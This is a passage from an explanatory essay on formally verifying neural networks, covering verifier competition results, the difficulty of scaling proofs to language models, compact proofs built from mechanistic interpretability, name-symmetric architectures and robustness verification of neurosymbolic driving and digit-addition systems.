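VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Its 18 properties all concern local robustness, with changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. The richest properties belong to much smaller networks. The proofs for the drone controller cover whole regions of possible states, and another set of problems involves checking whether a network's plans for a power grid come close enough to satisfying the physical constraints. The new specification language can express comparisons between several runs of a network, which made it possible to check whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic (whether a larger input always gives a larger output). Four programs found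 counterexamples to all 50 properties of this kind.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the toy language of 20 names and 10 verbs, and they show how far verifiers are from proving systematicity. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers took such a question, produced variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers. A verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all these lists. The proof covers nearby points, whatever sentences they represent. It doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box, and it doesn't verify the language model that produced the numbers.

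Researchers have to simplify vision transformers considerably before verifiers can handle them. The designers gave these networks only two or three layers, replaced one of the usual components, and accepted about 60% accuracy on a simple image test. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 problems unsettled. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result is less convincing because the designers had removed problems with known counterexamples. A program that always answered "holds" would have done equally well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

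Current language models are much larger. The open model that Zhang and colleagues trained to work with harnesses has 30 billion weights, about 200 times as many as VGG-16 and about 400,000 times as many as the larger of these vision transformers. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. To save memory, they tested two methods of splitting networks across two processors. One gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor. The other used interval bounds for some inner layers, which changed the final bounds by almost 800 on a six-layer network.

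Some researchers have tried to verify actual language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds on how very small changes to the numbers representing the input can affect the next token predicted by GPT-2 (124 million weights). For changes of up to 0.002, it certified the prediction in 40% of cases. But the method relies on an error estimate multiplied by a safety factor. Sampling and deliberate attacks exposed false certificates when the factor was 1.5 but none when it was 2, which is good evidence, but not a proof, that the certificates are correct at that setting.

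Recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time, have also been hard to verify. In one experiment in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), no verifier certified a single document for any network trained in the ordinary way. Even for one network whose training was meant to make bounds tighter, CROWN finished on only 5 of 30 short documents, typically taking about 21 minutes per bound. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have addressed transformers only "sparingly so far".

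### Proofs about parts of a network

Engineers who verify large systems usually divide them into components. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) explains the simplest rule for this, called assume-guarantee reasoning. If one component has property P whenever an assumption A is true, and another component guarantees A, then the two together have P. Engineers can verify each component without looking inside the other.

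*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea within a network. Its program, CoVeNN, divides a verification problem into a sequence of smaller ones and refines the assumptions between them until those assumptions are precise enough. On 7 networks and 140 properties, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as the leading verifiers in the comparison.

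The difficulty is finding a good assumption. In the network that computes h₁ − h₂, the first part produces the two hidden values and the second part subtracts them. Assuming that the values are equal is enough to prove that the output is 0. The assumption that both lie between 0 and 1 is true but too weak to prove this.

Assume-guarantee proofs also avoid the problem with Willkomm and colleagues' network, which got the parts of certain phrases right but the whole phrases wrong. These proofs concern what one part of the network passes to the next as it processes the whole input, so correct proofs about the parts can't together imply a false conclusion about the whole network.

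### Programs, trees and other symbolic systems

A symbolic program can be very hard to verify, like the one that swaps the names only for certain whole numbers. Rice's theorem (1953) shows how general the problem is. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting 0, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

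The theorem applies even to programs written in a clear symbolic language, and it extends to some transformers. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering can carry out any computation a program can, if there is no limit on how much they write. Without such a limit, no general decision procedure works for either programs or these transformers.

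A decision tree is a symbolic system that is easy to verify. It tests the input against a series of conditions, such as whether the temperature is above 30 degrees, and each path ends in a leaf with an answer. To check a simple specification, a verifier checks each leaf to see whether a permitted input could reach it and whether its answer is acceptable. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

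But practitioners often add up the outputs of many trees because the total is more accurate, and this makes verification NP-hard even though each tree is still easy to read. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula can be turned into a small tree. For "a or b or not c", the tree checks a, b and c in turn and outputs 1 as soon as one of them makes the clause true, or 0 if none does. With 50 clauses, the total can reach 50 only if some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that quickly found the highest possible total for any set of trees would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8^100 combinations of leaves, the same as the number of on/off combinations for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network.

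Each unit in a binarized network can take only two values, so a verifier can translate the network directly into logic and give it to a program that solves logical formulas. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver specifically for such networks. On a set of robustness problems, it answered 99% of the yes-or-no questions with certificates that a separate program could check, compared with 62% for the best earlier method.

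Certificates matter because verifiers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, and the fourth-placed program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. But translating a network into logic does not by itself make the network easy to verify. The traffic-sign classifiers in the competition were also binarized, and no program proved any property of them.

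Other networks are easy to verify because of how their designers arranged them. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions, takes the smallest value in each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these. To prove that the output never exceeds 5, a verifier can show for each group that no permitted input makes every function in it exceed 5. Each check is a standard linear problem, and there is only one per group. Ladner and colleagues report that researchers have developed fast algorithms for these networks, although they consist of ReLUs and weights like many others. Even general-purpose verifiers settled all 32 problems about them in the competition, and the largest of these networks had 67 million weights.

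### Writing a system so that someone can verify it

The best-known success in software verification is seL4. It is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet a formal specification. They kept the kernel small and avoided features of C that complicate proofs, such as function pointers and jumps from one point in the code to another. Even so, the proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that other projects could reuse, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. Other kernels have just as many symbols per line, but their developers did not write them with a proof in mind. AI may reduce the effort such proofs take, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) already uses language models to prove theorems about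 seL4.

Researchers can also make a network easier to verify by training it so that bounds on its outputs stay tight, but this also involves a trade-off. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen contributed problems about six image classifiers trained this way. Two of them were meant to withstand very small changes to pictures from a standard set. The wider of the two classified 85.4% of the pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was both correct and robust on 60.3%. The narrower one classified only 83.5% correctly, but the verifier proved that it was both correct and robust on 66.0%. The verifier also left more than twice as many problems unsettled for the wider network after 1,000 seconds each.

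Training of this kind makes individual proofs easier, but each proof covers only a small region around one image. The seL4 proof uses the structure of the code to cover every request that its specification allows a user's program to make.

### Using the same argument many times

Suppose that speakers of the toy language can join any number of sentences with "and". A symbolic program that reports who acts on whom could look up the three words of a simple sentence. It could split a longer input at the first "and", apply itself to both sides and combine the answers. To prove the program correct by induction, one first shows that it handles the 4,000 simple sentences correctly, and then that if it handles any two inputs correctly, it also correctly handles the input that joins them with "and". This proof covers infinitely many inputs.

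The proof follows the grammar, and it works because the program treats a sentence the same way wherever it occurs. Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical architecture can give a verifier this advantage because its operations apply to anything with the right form. Connectionist architecture doesn't guarantee this uniform treatment. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, but attention lets the words of one sentence affect how it processes another. So a proof that it handles two sentences correctly on their own doesn't show that it handles them correctly together.

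Induction doesn't require explicit symbols. Suppose a recurrent unit starts at 0 and, for each new word, halves its old value and adds a number between −1 and 1. If the old value lies between −2 and 2, half of it lies between −1 and 1, so the new value also lies between −2 and 2. Since the unit starts in this range, it stays there for texts of any length. The proof relies only on the unit starting in the range and repeating a calculation that never leads out of it. If the unit doubled its old value instead, it would still repeat the same calculation, but its value could grow without limit.

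A proof can be short, then, when the system has structure that lets one argument cover many cases, such as a repeated calculation, a pair of units that always agree or a part whose behaviour doesn't depend on what surrounds it. Symbolic systems often have such structure, and it is easy to see in a short grammar or well-organised code. But sums of decision trees can lack it even though their symbols are readable, and two-level lattice networks have it without any symbols. The classical objection does reflect a real difficulty for verifiers, because nothing in connectionist architecture ensures that a trained network contains useful structure of this kind. Someone has to find it in the weights, which is one aim of research on the mechanisms inside networks.

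## Can structure inside a network shorten a proof?

A proof about a network may need fewer steps if someone understands how the network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this reduction in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers small enough to understand almost completely.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention layer, no ReLUs and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

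An attention layer gives each input position a share of attention and passes on information from each position in proportion to its share. In these networks, a position's share depends almost entirely on the size of its number. Raising the number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The layer then copies the numbers that get the most attention. If the input is 5, 60, 12, 58, the 60 gets about twelve times as much attention as the 58, and the other two get almost none, so the output is 60.

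A compact proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overstates a network's accuracy, whatever its weights. Running the calculation on one network therefore gives a proven minimum for its accuracy. The argument is short and works for all 151 networks, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in the calculation.

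The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. It establishes that the network's answer for 5, 60, 12, 58 is correct by checking simpler inputs, such as 5, 60, 5, 58 and 12, 60, 12, 58. These keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other. Many inputs share the same simpler inputs, so the proof only has to cover combinations of three numbers. It saves more time by assuming the least favourable order of the numbers instead of trying every order.

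The shortest proofs avoid checking even combinations of three numbers. Because small numbers get so little attention, one worst-case calculation can cover every number that is far enough below the largest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
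| Group the small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of a problem that also affects interval bounds. A score in the network may be the sum of two terms that both depend on the same number. The crude calculation finds the worst case for each term separately, even if the two worst cases require different values of that number. Gross and colleagues moved the part that depends mainly on the shared number out of one term and into the other before finding the worst cases. This took little extra arithmetic and doubled the bound.

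Unlike proofs of local robustness, these proofs account for every possible input. But we can't tell from a bound of 95.3% whether the network gets the remaining inputs wrong or the proof was too weak to cover them. No such proof could meet a specification that requires the right answer every time, because an average network in this group gets about 13,000 inputs wrong.

Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. A compact proof can therefore test both a network and an explanation of it, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is.

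### Noise that a proof cannot ignore

The shortest proofs are loose mainly because parts of the network have no structure that anyone can describe. The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of numbers. In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each table. The remainder looked like noise and changed the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. That is fairly harmless, since raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale. But calculating the 1.85 limit requires multiplying the four tables together, a computation-heavy step that the shortest proofs have to avoid.

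A method that takes less computation measures the size of each leftover table separately and multiplies the sizes, which are roughly 10, 4, 4 and 10. With the exact sizes, this gives a limit of 2,732 instead of 1.85. The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so the larger limit can't rule out 0 getting more attention than 63, and a proof relying on it would establish nothing.

The limit is so high because it allows for each table amplifying exactly the errors that come out of the one before. Random tables rarely line up like this, but a proof has to rule it out. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error. A cleverer calculation brought the limit down to 5.67 without multiplying all four tables. The researchers suspect, though, that many networks have no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. One alternative is to argue about the typical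 case instead of the worst one, which could provide good evidence about a network but not a guarantee.

### From toy tasks to language models

Most networks contain ReLU layers, which these transformers lacked. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to one such layer, in transformers that add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. They found that each of the layer's units acts like one rectangle in a sum that approximates the area under a curve, which the network needs to work out its answer. This let them calculate an upper limit on the layer's error from its weights, without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. In the network they studied most closely, the proved limits were between 48% and 70% of the correct value, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. These limits show that the explanation is at least partly right, but they are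 too loose to prove that the network's answers are correct.

In all this work, people had to devise a proof for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes to automate this step with a crosscoder, a tool that uses a single list of features to describe the activity in several layers of a network. The proof would go through the network layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most the previous error times the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge a difference, plus any new error in the description. Suppose each of ten layers can at most double a difference, and each adds an error of 0.1. The upper bound on the error after the tenth layer is then 102.3.

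Current crosscoders give useful bounds on individual ReLU layers of a story-writing model with 33 million weights, but not on the whole network. Part of the new error comes from several features affecting the same unit at once. A change to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share of a typical unit's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the network's activity almost as accurately. This makes each layer easier to reason about, but it has not yet produced a proof about the whole model.

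Ladner and Althoff (2026) made a similar point about GPT-2 in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers often study a layer of a language model through a stand-in, a second network that imitates the layer or its output and whose units, called features, are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym could change which features were strongest. For one type of stand-in for GPT-2, the overlap between the top 20 features before and after the replacement was 0.27 in the worst layer, where 1 means the same 20 features. GPT-2's own next-word prediction also changed for 21% of these small paraphrases, so the stand-ins were not the only source of instability.

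They then used a verifier to prove an upper limit on the gap between a layer and its stand-in throughout a region around a sentence. The limit was higher in later layers. The gaps they found by searching for bad cases also grew, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase. Retraining the stand-in for one layer cut the proved limit by about 90%. Combining such results into a proof about the whole model requires each layer's region to contain everything the previous layer can produce. For GPT-2's sixth layer, the region was still about five times too small.

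Other work uses a part of the original network instead of a stand-in. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find parts of vision models that provably agree with the whole model throughout a region of inputs. In two years the method has moved from toy tasks to individual layers of real language models, but it has not produced useful proofs about how a whole language model behaves.

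### Mechanisms that resemble symbols

Proofs would benefit most from structure that works the same way for many inputs, as the operations of a classical system do. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, found a mechanism of this kind in a small transformer. It learned a task similar to Lake and Baroni's, in which each episode defines new words by example. In one episode, A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and the examples show that "B S D" becomes pink blue pink. The network then has to translate "A S B". Tang and colleagues describe its method in three steps:

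1. Unbind: replace the colours in the example with the positions of their words, so that pink blue pink becomes third, first, third.
2. Rebind: attach the words in the question to those positions, so that first is now red and third is blue.
3. Produce: read off the colours in the order third, first, third, which gives blue red blue.

They traced each step to particular attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms within a layer. When they edited the activity in this circuit, the output changed as they had predicted. The positions work much like variables, because the same positions are used for any colour. The positions also resemble the roles in Smolensky's tensor products, which stay the same no matter which names fill them.

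If the network carried out these steps exactly, it should have answered every question correctly, but it got only 94% of test episodes right. Tang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that could account for the behaviour, but other heads also do some of the same work. A proof would have to cover those heads and anything else in the network that can affect the answer.

The parts of larger networks may be harder to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons, or units, are the wrong parts to interpret, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in a vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

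This is why researchers use stand-ins for layers, with units that are easier to label. But a proof that refers to those units must also bound the difference between the stand-in and the layer it approximates.

### How wrong can a description be?

Smolensky held that symbolic descriptions of networks are only approximately true, and that an exact account has to refer to the units and their connections. If so, a symbolic description can support an exact guarantee only when combined with a bound on how far the network can depart from it on any input.

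Smolensky's tensor products show how this works. With the vectors used earlier, the pattern for "John loves Mary" is (3, 1, −1, 3). Adding the third number to twice the fourth and dividing by 5 gives 1 if John acts and −1 if Mary does. If a trained network produces these patterns only approximately, with each number off by at most e, the result is off by at most (e + 2e)/5, or 0.6e. If someone proves that e is never more than 1.6, the result is off by less than 1, so its sign always identifies the right person even though the patterns are approximate.

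Limiting the average error is not enough. If a network matches the description perfectly on 3,999 sentences and is off by 4 on one, its average error is 0.001, but it may still name the wrong person in that sentence.

Most measures of compositional structure are averages. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained a simple operator to predict a network's internal state for a phrase like "walk twice" from its state for "walk". In an experiment that added different amounts of noise to the training data, the operator's average error accounted for 73% of the variation in how well the networks handled new commands. One weakness is that An and Du define the state for a combined phrase as the average of the states of its parts, which may make some phrases look compositional by definition. Even without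 this weakness, an average could give evidence about which networks to trust more, but it could not certify any of them.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did limit the error for every input. They trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Many of the networks had learned an approximate symmetry, in which the score for a proposed answer depends only on how it departs from the right one. A network with exactly this symmetry would get either every pair right or every pair wrong. The proof has four steps:

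1. Build an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. Run it once to find the margin by which the right answer beats all the others.
3. For each pair, limit how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pair as proved if the margin is larger than this limit.

This method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every pair, and the advantage should grow with the number of rearrangements. It proved nothing for about half of the networks. Many of these did not fit the description, which suggests that the proofs failed because of a real gap in the explanation.

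A description can also be true but of little use in a proof. Other researchers had explained such networks by noting that each unit responds in nearly the same way to certain groups of rearrangements. This was true of every network Wu and colleagues examined, but it left so much else about the networks unspecified that their proofs based on it never gave a bound above 0%.

### Building the symmetry in

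Wu and colleagues had to limit an error because training had produced the symmetry only approximately. An engineer can instead choose an architecture that is exactly symmetric whatever its weights. In the toy language, the useful symmetry is permutation equivariance over names, which means that swapping names in the input swaps the same names in the output and changes nothing else.

One way to get this is to give each name its own group of units, whose input indicates whether the name comes first or last in the sentence. All groups use the same weights and affect each other only through totals taken over all the groups. In a very simple layer of this kind, each name has one number, and the number's new value is *a* times its old value plus *b* times the total of all the names' old values.

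Let a be 2 and b be 1, and suppose John, Mary and Bill have the values 1, 0 and 0. The total is 1, so their new values are 3, 1 and 1. If John and Mary swap their old values, giving 0, 1 and 0, the new values are 1, 3 and 1. John's and Mary's results also swap, as they would for any a and b. An ordinary layer for three names would have nine separate weights, and training could set them so that swapping the old values doesn't swap the results. Applying a ReLU to each value preserves the symmetry, and so does stacking several such layers.

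Renaming can turn "John loves Mary" into any other sentence in which one person loves another. Renaming changes the correct answer and the network's answer in the same way, so if the network is right about one of these 380 sentences, it is right about them all. The same is true of the 20 sentences like "John loves John". Each verb therefore needs two checks, one with two different names and one with a repeated name. With 10 verbs, 20 checks prove that the network is correct on all 4,000 sentences. With a million names instead of 20, 20 checks would still be enough.

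The architecture guarantees this, and claim A is true of such a network for exchanges of names. No weights can make it handle "John loves Mary" correctly but not "Mary loves John". It still isn't a classical symbol system, because its units only add up weighted inputs and apply ReLUs, and it doesn't build a sentence out of symbols that its operations can take apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly reply that nothing in connectionism requires this architecture, but that objection matters only to a theory of mind.

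A symmetry of this kind would also have prevented one failure of Lake and Baroni's network, whose accuracy on one phrase depended heavily on which colour was held out. If the architecture had treated colours as interchangeable, accuracy would have been the same for every colour, whatever the weights. That accuracy could still have been low, because the symmetry doesn't ensure that a network combines rules correctly. For the same reason, the symmetry would not have helped with Willkomm and colleagues' phrases, where the network failed on the pattern f, g, f.

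Longer inputs need more checks. When "and" joins two sentences, there are four places for names and 15 ways in which names can repeat among them. With 100 pairs of verbs, that makes 1,500 checks, compared with 16 million possible inputs. Three sentences need 203,000 checks instead of 64 billion. These savings are large, but five sentences already need more than 11 billion checks. For a proof to cover inputs of any length, the network would also need a structure that supports something like induction.

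The symmetry is also wrong for many tasks. A network that treats all names as interchangeable can't learn anything about a particular person, such as who owns an account. An engineer can supply that fact in the input, but then the owner's name is no longer interchangeable with a stranger's, and each kind of person needs separate checks.

The whole system must have the symmetry too. Language models often split a rare name into several tokens and keep a common one whole, which would break the symmetry before the first layer. Rounding can also break it, because a computer may get slightly different totals when it adds the same numbers in a different order. If the right answer scores clearly higher than the others in each check, showing that the rounding error stays small is enough to repair the proof.

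### What training data can guarantee

A theorem about training could also shorten proofs, because it would cover every network that a given method produces from given data. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) proved such theorems for kernel models, which keep their internal representations fixed and learn only how to combine them into an output. Very wide neural networks can behave almost the same way.

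Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For example, "John loves Mary" is as similar to "John loves Bill" as it is to "Sue loves Mary". Under this assumption, they prove that a kernel model's output for a new input is a sum of values, one for each component and each combination of components that also occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. If the input is a new pair of components, the output is one value for the first component plus one for the second.

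Some tasks fit this form. In a toy sentence, the first name alone determines who acts, so a kernel model could learn to identify that person in new sentences. Other tasks do not fit. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the output should be positive for two items from the same group and negative otherwise. If all four pairs below are new, the outputs for (A, B) and (D, E) must add up to the same total as those for (A, E) and (D, B), because both totals contain the same four values. But the first total should be positive and the second negative. The model therefore can't get all four pairs right, however many other pairs it is trained on, even if a person could work out the groups from those pairs.

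Even when a task fits, the model may generalise badly. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a memorisation leak, in which the model stores part of each training answer under the exact combination of components, where it doesn't help with new combinations. In one example, the model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4 from training pairs that all include 0. It learns these pairs perfectly, but with one typical representation, its answers to new pairs are two thirds of the correct sum, so it gives about 2.7 for 3 + 1. The theorem gives this factor exactly, so anyone who knows the training data and the representation can calculate the model's errors on new pairs without running it.

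A shortcut can do more damage, making a model wrong on every object of a kind missing from its training data. Suppose a signal tells the model whether to sort objects by shape or by colour, and each shape and each colour belongs to category 1 or 2. The training data leave out every object with a category 2 shape and a category 1 colour. A model that always answers 1 when the signal is "shape" and 2 when it is "colour" is right two thirds of the time on the remaining objects, but always wrong on the missing ones. Kernel models got either all or none of the missing objects right, depending on their representations.

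Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same tendencies in three kinds of deep image network. The networks' answers to new sums were too small. On the sorting task, they did worse than chance when the training data left out all of these objects, but better than chance when the data left out fewer. This adds a condition to those that Redhardt and colleagues identified. Training data should cover every component in varied combinations, without rewarding a simpler rule that fails on the missing combinations.

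The theorems apply only to kernel models. Lippl and Stachenfeld found in experiments that deep networks matched the theory's predictions in most respects, but they did not establish a limit on how far a network can depart from those predictions, and they did not test large language models. An engineer can use the theory to choose better training data, but would still have to verify the trained network.

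## Does adding a symbolic reasoner make the whole system easier to verify?

An engineer can join a neural network to an explicit symbolic component, such as a set of logical rules, instead of searching the trained network for useful structure. Researchers call the result a neurosymbolic system. In a common design, the network turns raw input, such as a camera image, into probabilities for a few symbols, and the rules determine what follows from them.

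The hope is that the neural network and the symbolic reasoner make up for each other's weaknesses. In its call for proposals for the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program, the US military's research agency, DARPA (2022), argued that symbolic systems "can be assured but are not robust" to real-world uncertainty, while machine learning lacks transparency and robustness. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* gives the program's definition of a trustworthy system, which begins with robustness to perturbations, including hostile ones.

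DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names eight organisations that would design hybrid systems. Four of them would also work out how to gather evidence that such systems are correct, so DARPA did not assume that adding symbols would provide this assurance. The program was to start in computer games and end with a live exercise in which a machine carries out a surveillance mission by itself. That exercise would test only the situations that arose in it, so any guarantee would have to come from the assurance work.

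### Two rules for a car

In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) developed a way to prove that a neurosymbolic system is robust. In their main example, two networks process the same dashcam image. One estimates the probability of a red light and the probability of a car in front. The other gives the probabilities of accelerating and braking. The symbolic part consists of two rules:

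- If there is a red light or a car in front, brake.
- Either accelerate or brake, but not both.

Each of the four symbols can be true or false, which makes 16 combinations. Five of them satisfy both rules. In four of these, the car brakes, whatever is on the road. In the fifth, it accelerates, and there is neither a red light nor a car in front. The system adds up the probabilities of these five combinations to get the probability that its behaviour satisfies the rules. This method is called weighted model counting, because logicians call a combination that satisfies a formula a "model" of it. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) describes it as a dominant framework for probabilistic reasoning.

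For these two rules, the sum simplifies to a short formula, in which each name stands for a probability:

(1 − car) × (1 − red light) × accelerate + brake

If the probabilities are 0.8 for a car, 0.6 for a red light, 0.3 for accelerating and 0.7 for braking, the result is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724.

The formula treats accelerating and braking as the two outcomes of one choice, so their probabilities must add to 1. If they were independent events, the car could do both or neither, and the five permitted combinations would have a total probability of only 0.497. The difference matters because Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust only if the result stays above 0.5 for every permitted change.

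### From ranges to a range

To check this, a verifier first bounds the outputs of the two networks. Suppose that small changes to the image can move the probability of a car between 0.7 and 0.9, a red light between 0.5 and 0.7, accelerating between 0.2 and 0.4, and braking between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula's value is lowest when a car and a red light are as likely as possible and accelerating and braking are as unlikely as possible, which gives 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.606. The opposite choices give the highest value, 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.86. Since 0.606 is above 0.5, the verifier can certify the image.

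This range is slightly too wide. Accelerating and braking can't both be at their minimum, because 0.2 and 0.6 don't add up to 1. Accounting for this narrows the range to 0.612–0.83. Interval bounds had the same problem with the network that computes h₁ − h₂.

The formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so Manginas and colleagues could attach it to the networks as if it were a few extra layers. They then ran an existing network verifier on the combined system, so nobody had to build a new one for the logic.

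### The reasoner's own hard problem

In the driving formula, raising the probability of a car can only lower the result, so the highest car probability gives the lowest result. In other rules, the direction of the effect can depend on another input. For example, the probability that exactly one of two independent events A and B happens is A × (1 − B) + B × (1 − A). Raising A raises this probability if B is below 0.5 but lowers it if B is above 0.5. If A and B both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the result lies between 0.48 and 0.52. Interval bounds treat the two products separately and give 0.32 to 0.72, a range ten times as wide.

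For formulas of this kind, the highest and lowest results always occur at corners, the cases in which every probability is at one end of its range, so an exact method has to try the corners. There are 2^n corners for n symbols, and each requires its own weighted count over up to 2^n combinations of true and false. With 30 symbols, that means about a billion corners and up to a billion combinations at each.

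Manginas and colleagues proved that a yes-or-no version of this problem is NP^PP-complete. NP contains problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. PP contains problems that depend on counting, such as whether most assignments of true and false to a formula's variables satisfy it. In an NP^PP problem, checking even one proposed solution can require solving a counting problem. Verifying a ReLU network alone is NP-complete, so the logical part of the system is probably harder to analyse exactly than the neural part in the worst case.

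Much of the counting needs to happen only once, because the rules are the same for every image. An engineer can compile the rules in advance into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications like the driving formula. Each weighted count then takes one pass through the circuit. Each image still requires a search over corners, but that search is now an NP problem with no hard counting problem inside it.

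Compiling can still require a lot of computation, and the circuit may be exponentially larger than the rules. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) explains that training also relies on compiled circuits, because it may need the same count thousands of times. The European project NeSySCALE is looking for methods that require less computation. According to its description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the amount of computation needed for weighted model counting is an obstacle to practical use.

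### Adding handwritten digits

Manginas and colleagues tested their method on a system that adds handwritten digits. A network with 98% accuracy reads each image, and the symbolic part computes a probability for every possible sum. The symbolic part grows quickly with the number of digits. Two digits can add up to 17 in two ways, 8 + 9 and 9 + 8, but five digits can do so in 4,335 ways.

This system's architecture guarantees a kind of systematicity. The same network reads every image, and the order of the digits doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the order of an image of a 2 and an image of a 7 therefore can't change the system's answer, whatever the network's weights. If the system reads each digit correctly and with certainty, it will add any combination of them correctly.

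Verification was still difficult. Manginas and colleagues compared two methods that both used interval bounds for the network. One also used interval bounds for the symbolic part, while the other solved that part exactly. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each method certified when every pixel value could change by up to 0.001. The last column gives a rough estimate of the percentage expected if each image independently had a 95.2% chance of passing, the figure that matches the result for two digits.

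| Digits | Approximate reasoning | Exact reasoning | Expected from the images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% | 78.1% |

Exact reasoning gained less than two percentage points, even with five digits. We would expect almost all of the decline just from longer sums giving the network more images to get wrong. The rules of addition are always correct, but they can't compensate for an image that the verifier fails to certify.

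Exact reasoning also required far more computation. It could use up to 1,024 processor threads, while the approximate method used one. When pixel values could change by up to 0.01, the exact method did not solve any five-digit problems within 72 hours.

Verifying the network exactly was slow even without the rules. Manginas and colleagues tried Marabou, an exact verifier, but it did not support some of the operations in the combined system. On the digit-reading network alone, Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image.

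### Driving images

The second experiment applied the two driving rules to frames from real dashcam videos. Each image consists of 230,400 numbers, and the two networks have six layers each. They were right about 97.2% and 96.3% of their test images. Manginas and colleagues certified the following shares of the images:

| Largest change to any pixel value | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
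| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can record is about 0.004, so the method certified no images once the changes reached a quarter of that size.

Some of the uncertified images may still be robust. Solving the symbolic part exactly gave nearly identical results, so the logic did not cause the problem. Manginas and colleagues attribute most of the computation and most of the looseness in the bounds to the networks. The method took less than a tenth of a second per image, which leaves room for slower methods with tighter bounds. They suggest using such methods or training the networks so that their bounds stay tight, either of which would improve the neural side of the proof.

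### From one decision to unlimited time

Symbolic reasoning is more useful when a network controls a physical system using a few measurements. The proof can then use symbols even if the system does not.

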